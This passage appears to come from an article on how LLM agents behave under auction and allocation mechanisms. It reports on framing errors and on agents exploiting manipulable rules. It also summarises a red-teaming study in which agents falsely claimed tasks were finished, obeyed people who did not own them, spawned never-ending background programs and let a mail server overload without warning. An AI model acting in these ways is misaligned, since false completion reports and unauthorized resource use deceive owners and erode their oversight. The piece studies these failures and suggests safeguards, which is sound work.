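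The more capable models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did much better and were off by only 3 cents on average under the standard rules. They explained why honest bidding was safe in 45% of their plans, compared with 2.7% for the weaker group. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, which is equally correct, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it derived the best strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two thirds of one's value. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A developer therefore needs to test the description of a mechanism as well as the mechanism.

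*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also found that truthfulness in a sealed-bid VCG auction depended on the model. The agents in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* were able to exploit a manipulable rule. So a developer can't assume that agents will be too naive to exploit a faulty allocator, or that they will be honest just because the rules make honesty the best strategy.

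Lovén and colleagues motivate their market partly with evidence that agents use resources without authorization and make false reports, behavior they say mechanism design aims to deter. The evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

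Most of the false reports were claims that a task was finished, such as an agent saying it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The resource problems began with requests from people who did not own the agents. One researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, and the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. At OpenAI's standard input price for GPT-6.2 Astra, that would cost about 50 cents. In another test, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs that would never stop, then announced that the setup was complete. In a third, ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each overloaded a mail server, and the agent never warned its owner that storage was filling up.

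These agents followed instructions from the wrong people or misjudged what they had done. None of them overstated a job's value to get more compute, so prices that encourage truthful reporting would not correct either mistake. A spending limit would at least cap the owner's costs, and the developer can check claims of finished work against logs that the agent cannot edit.
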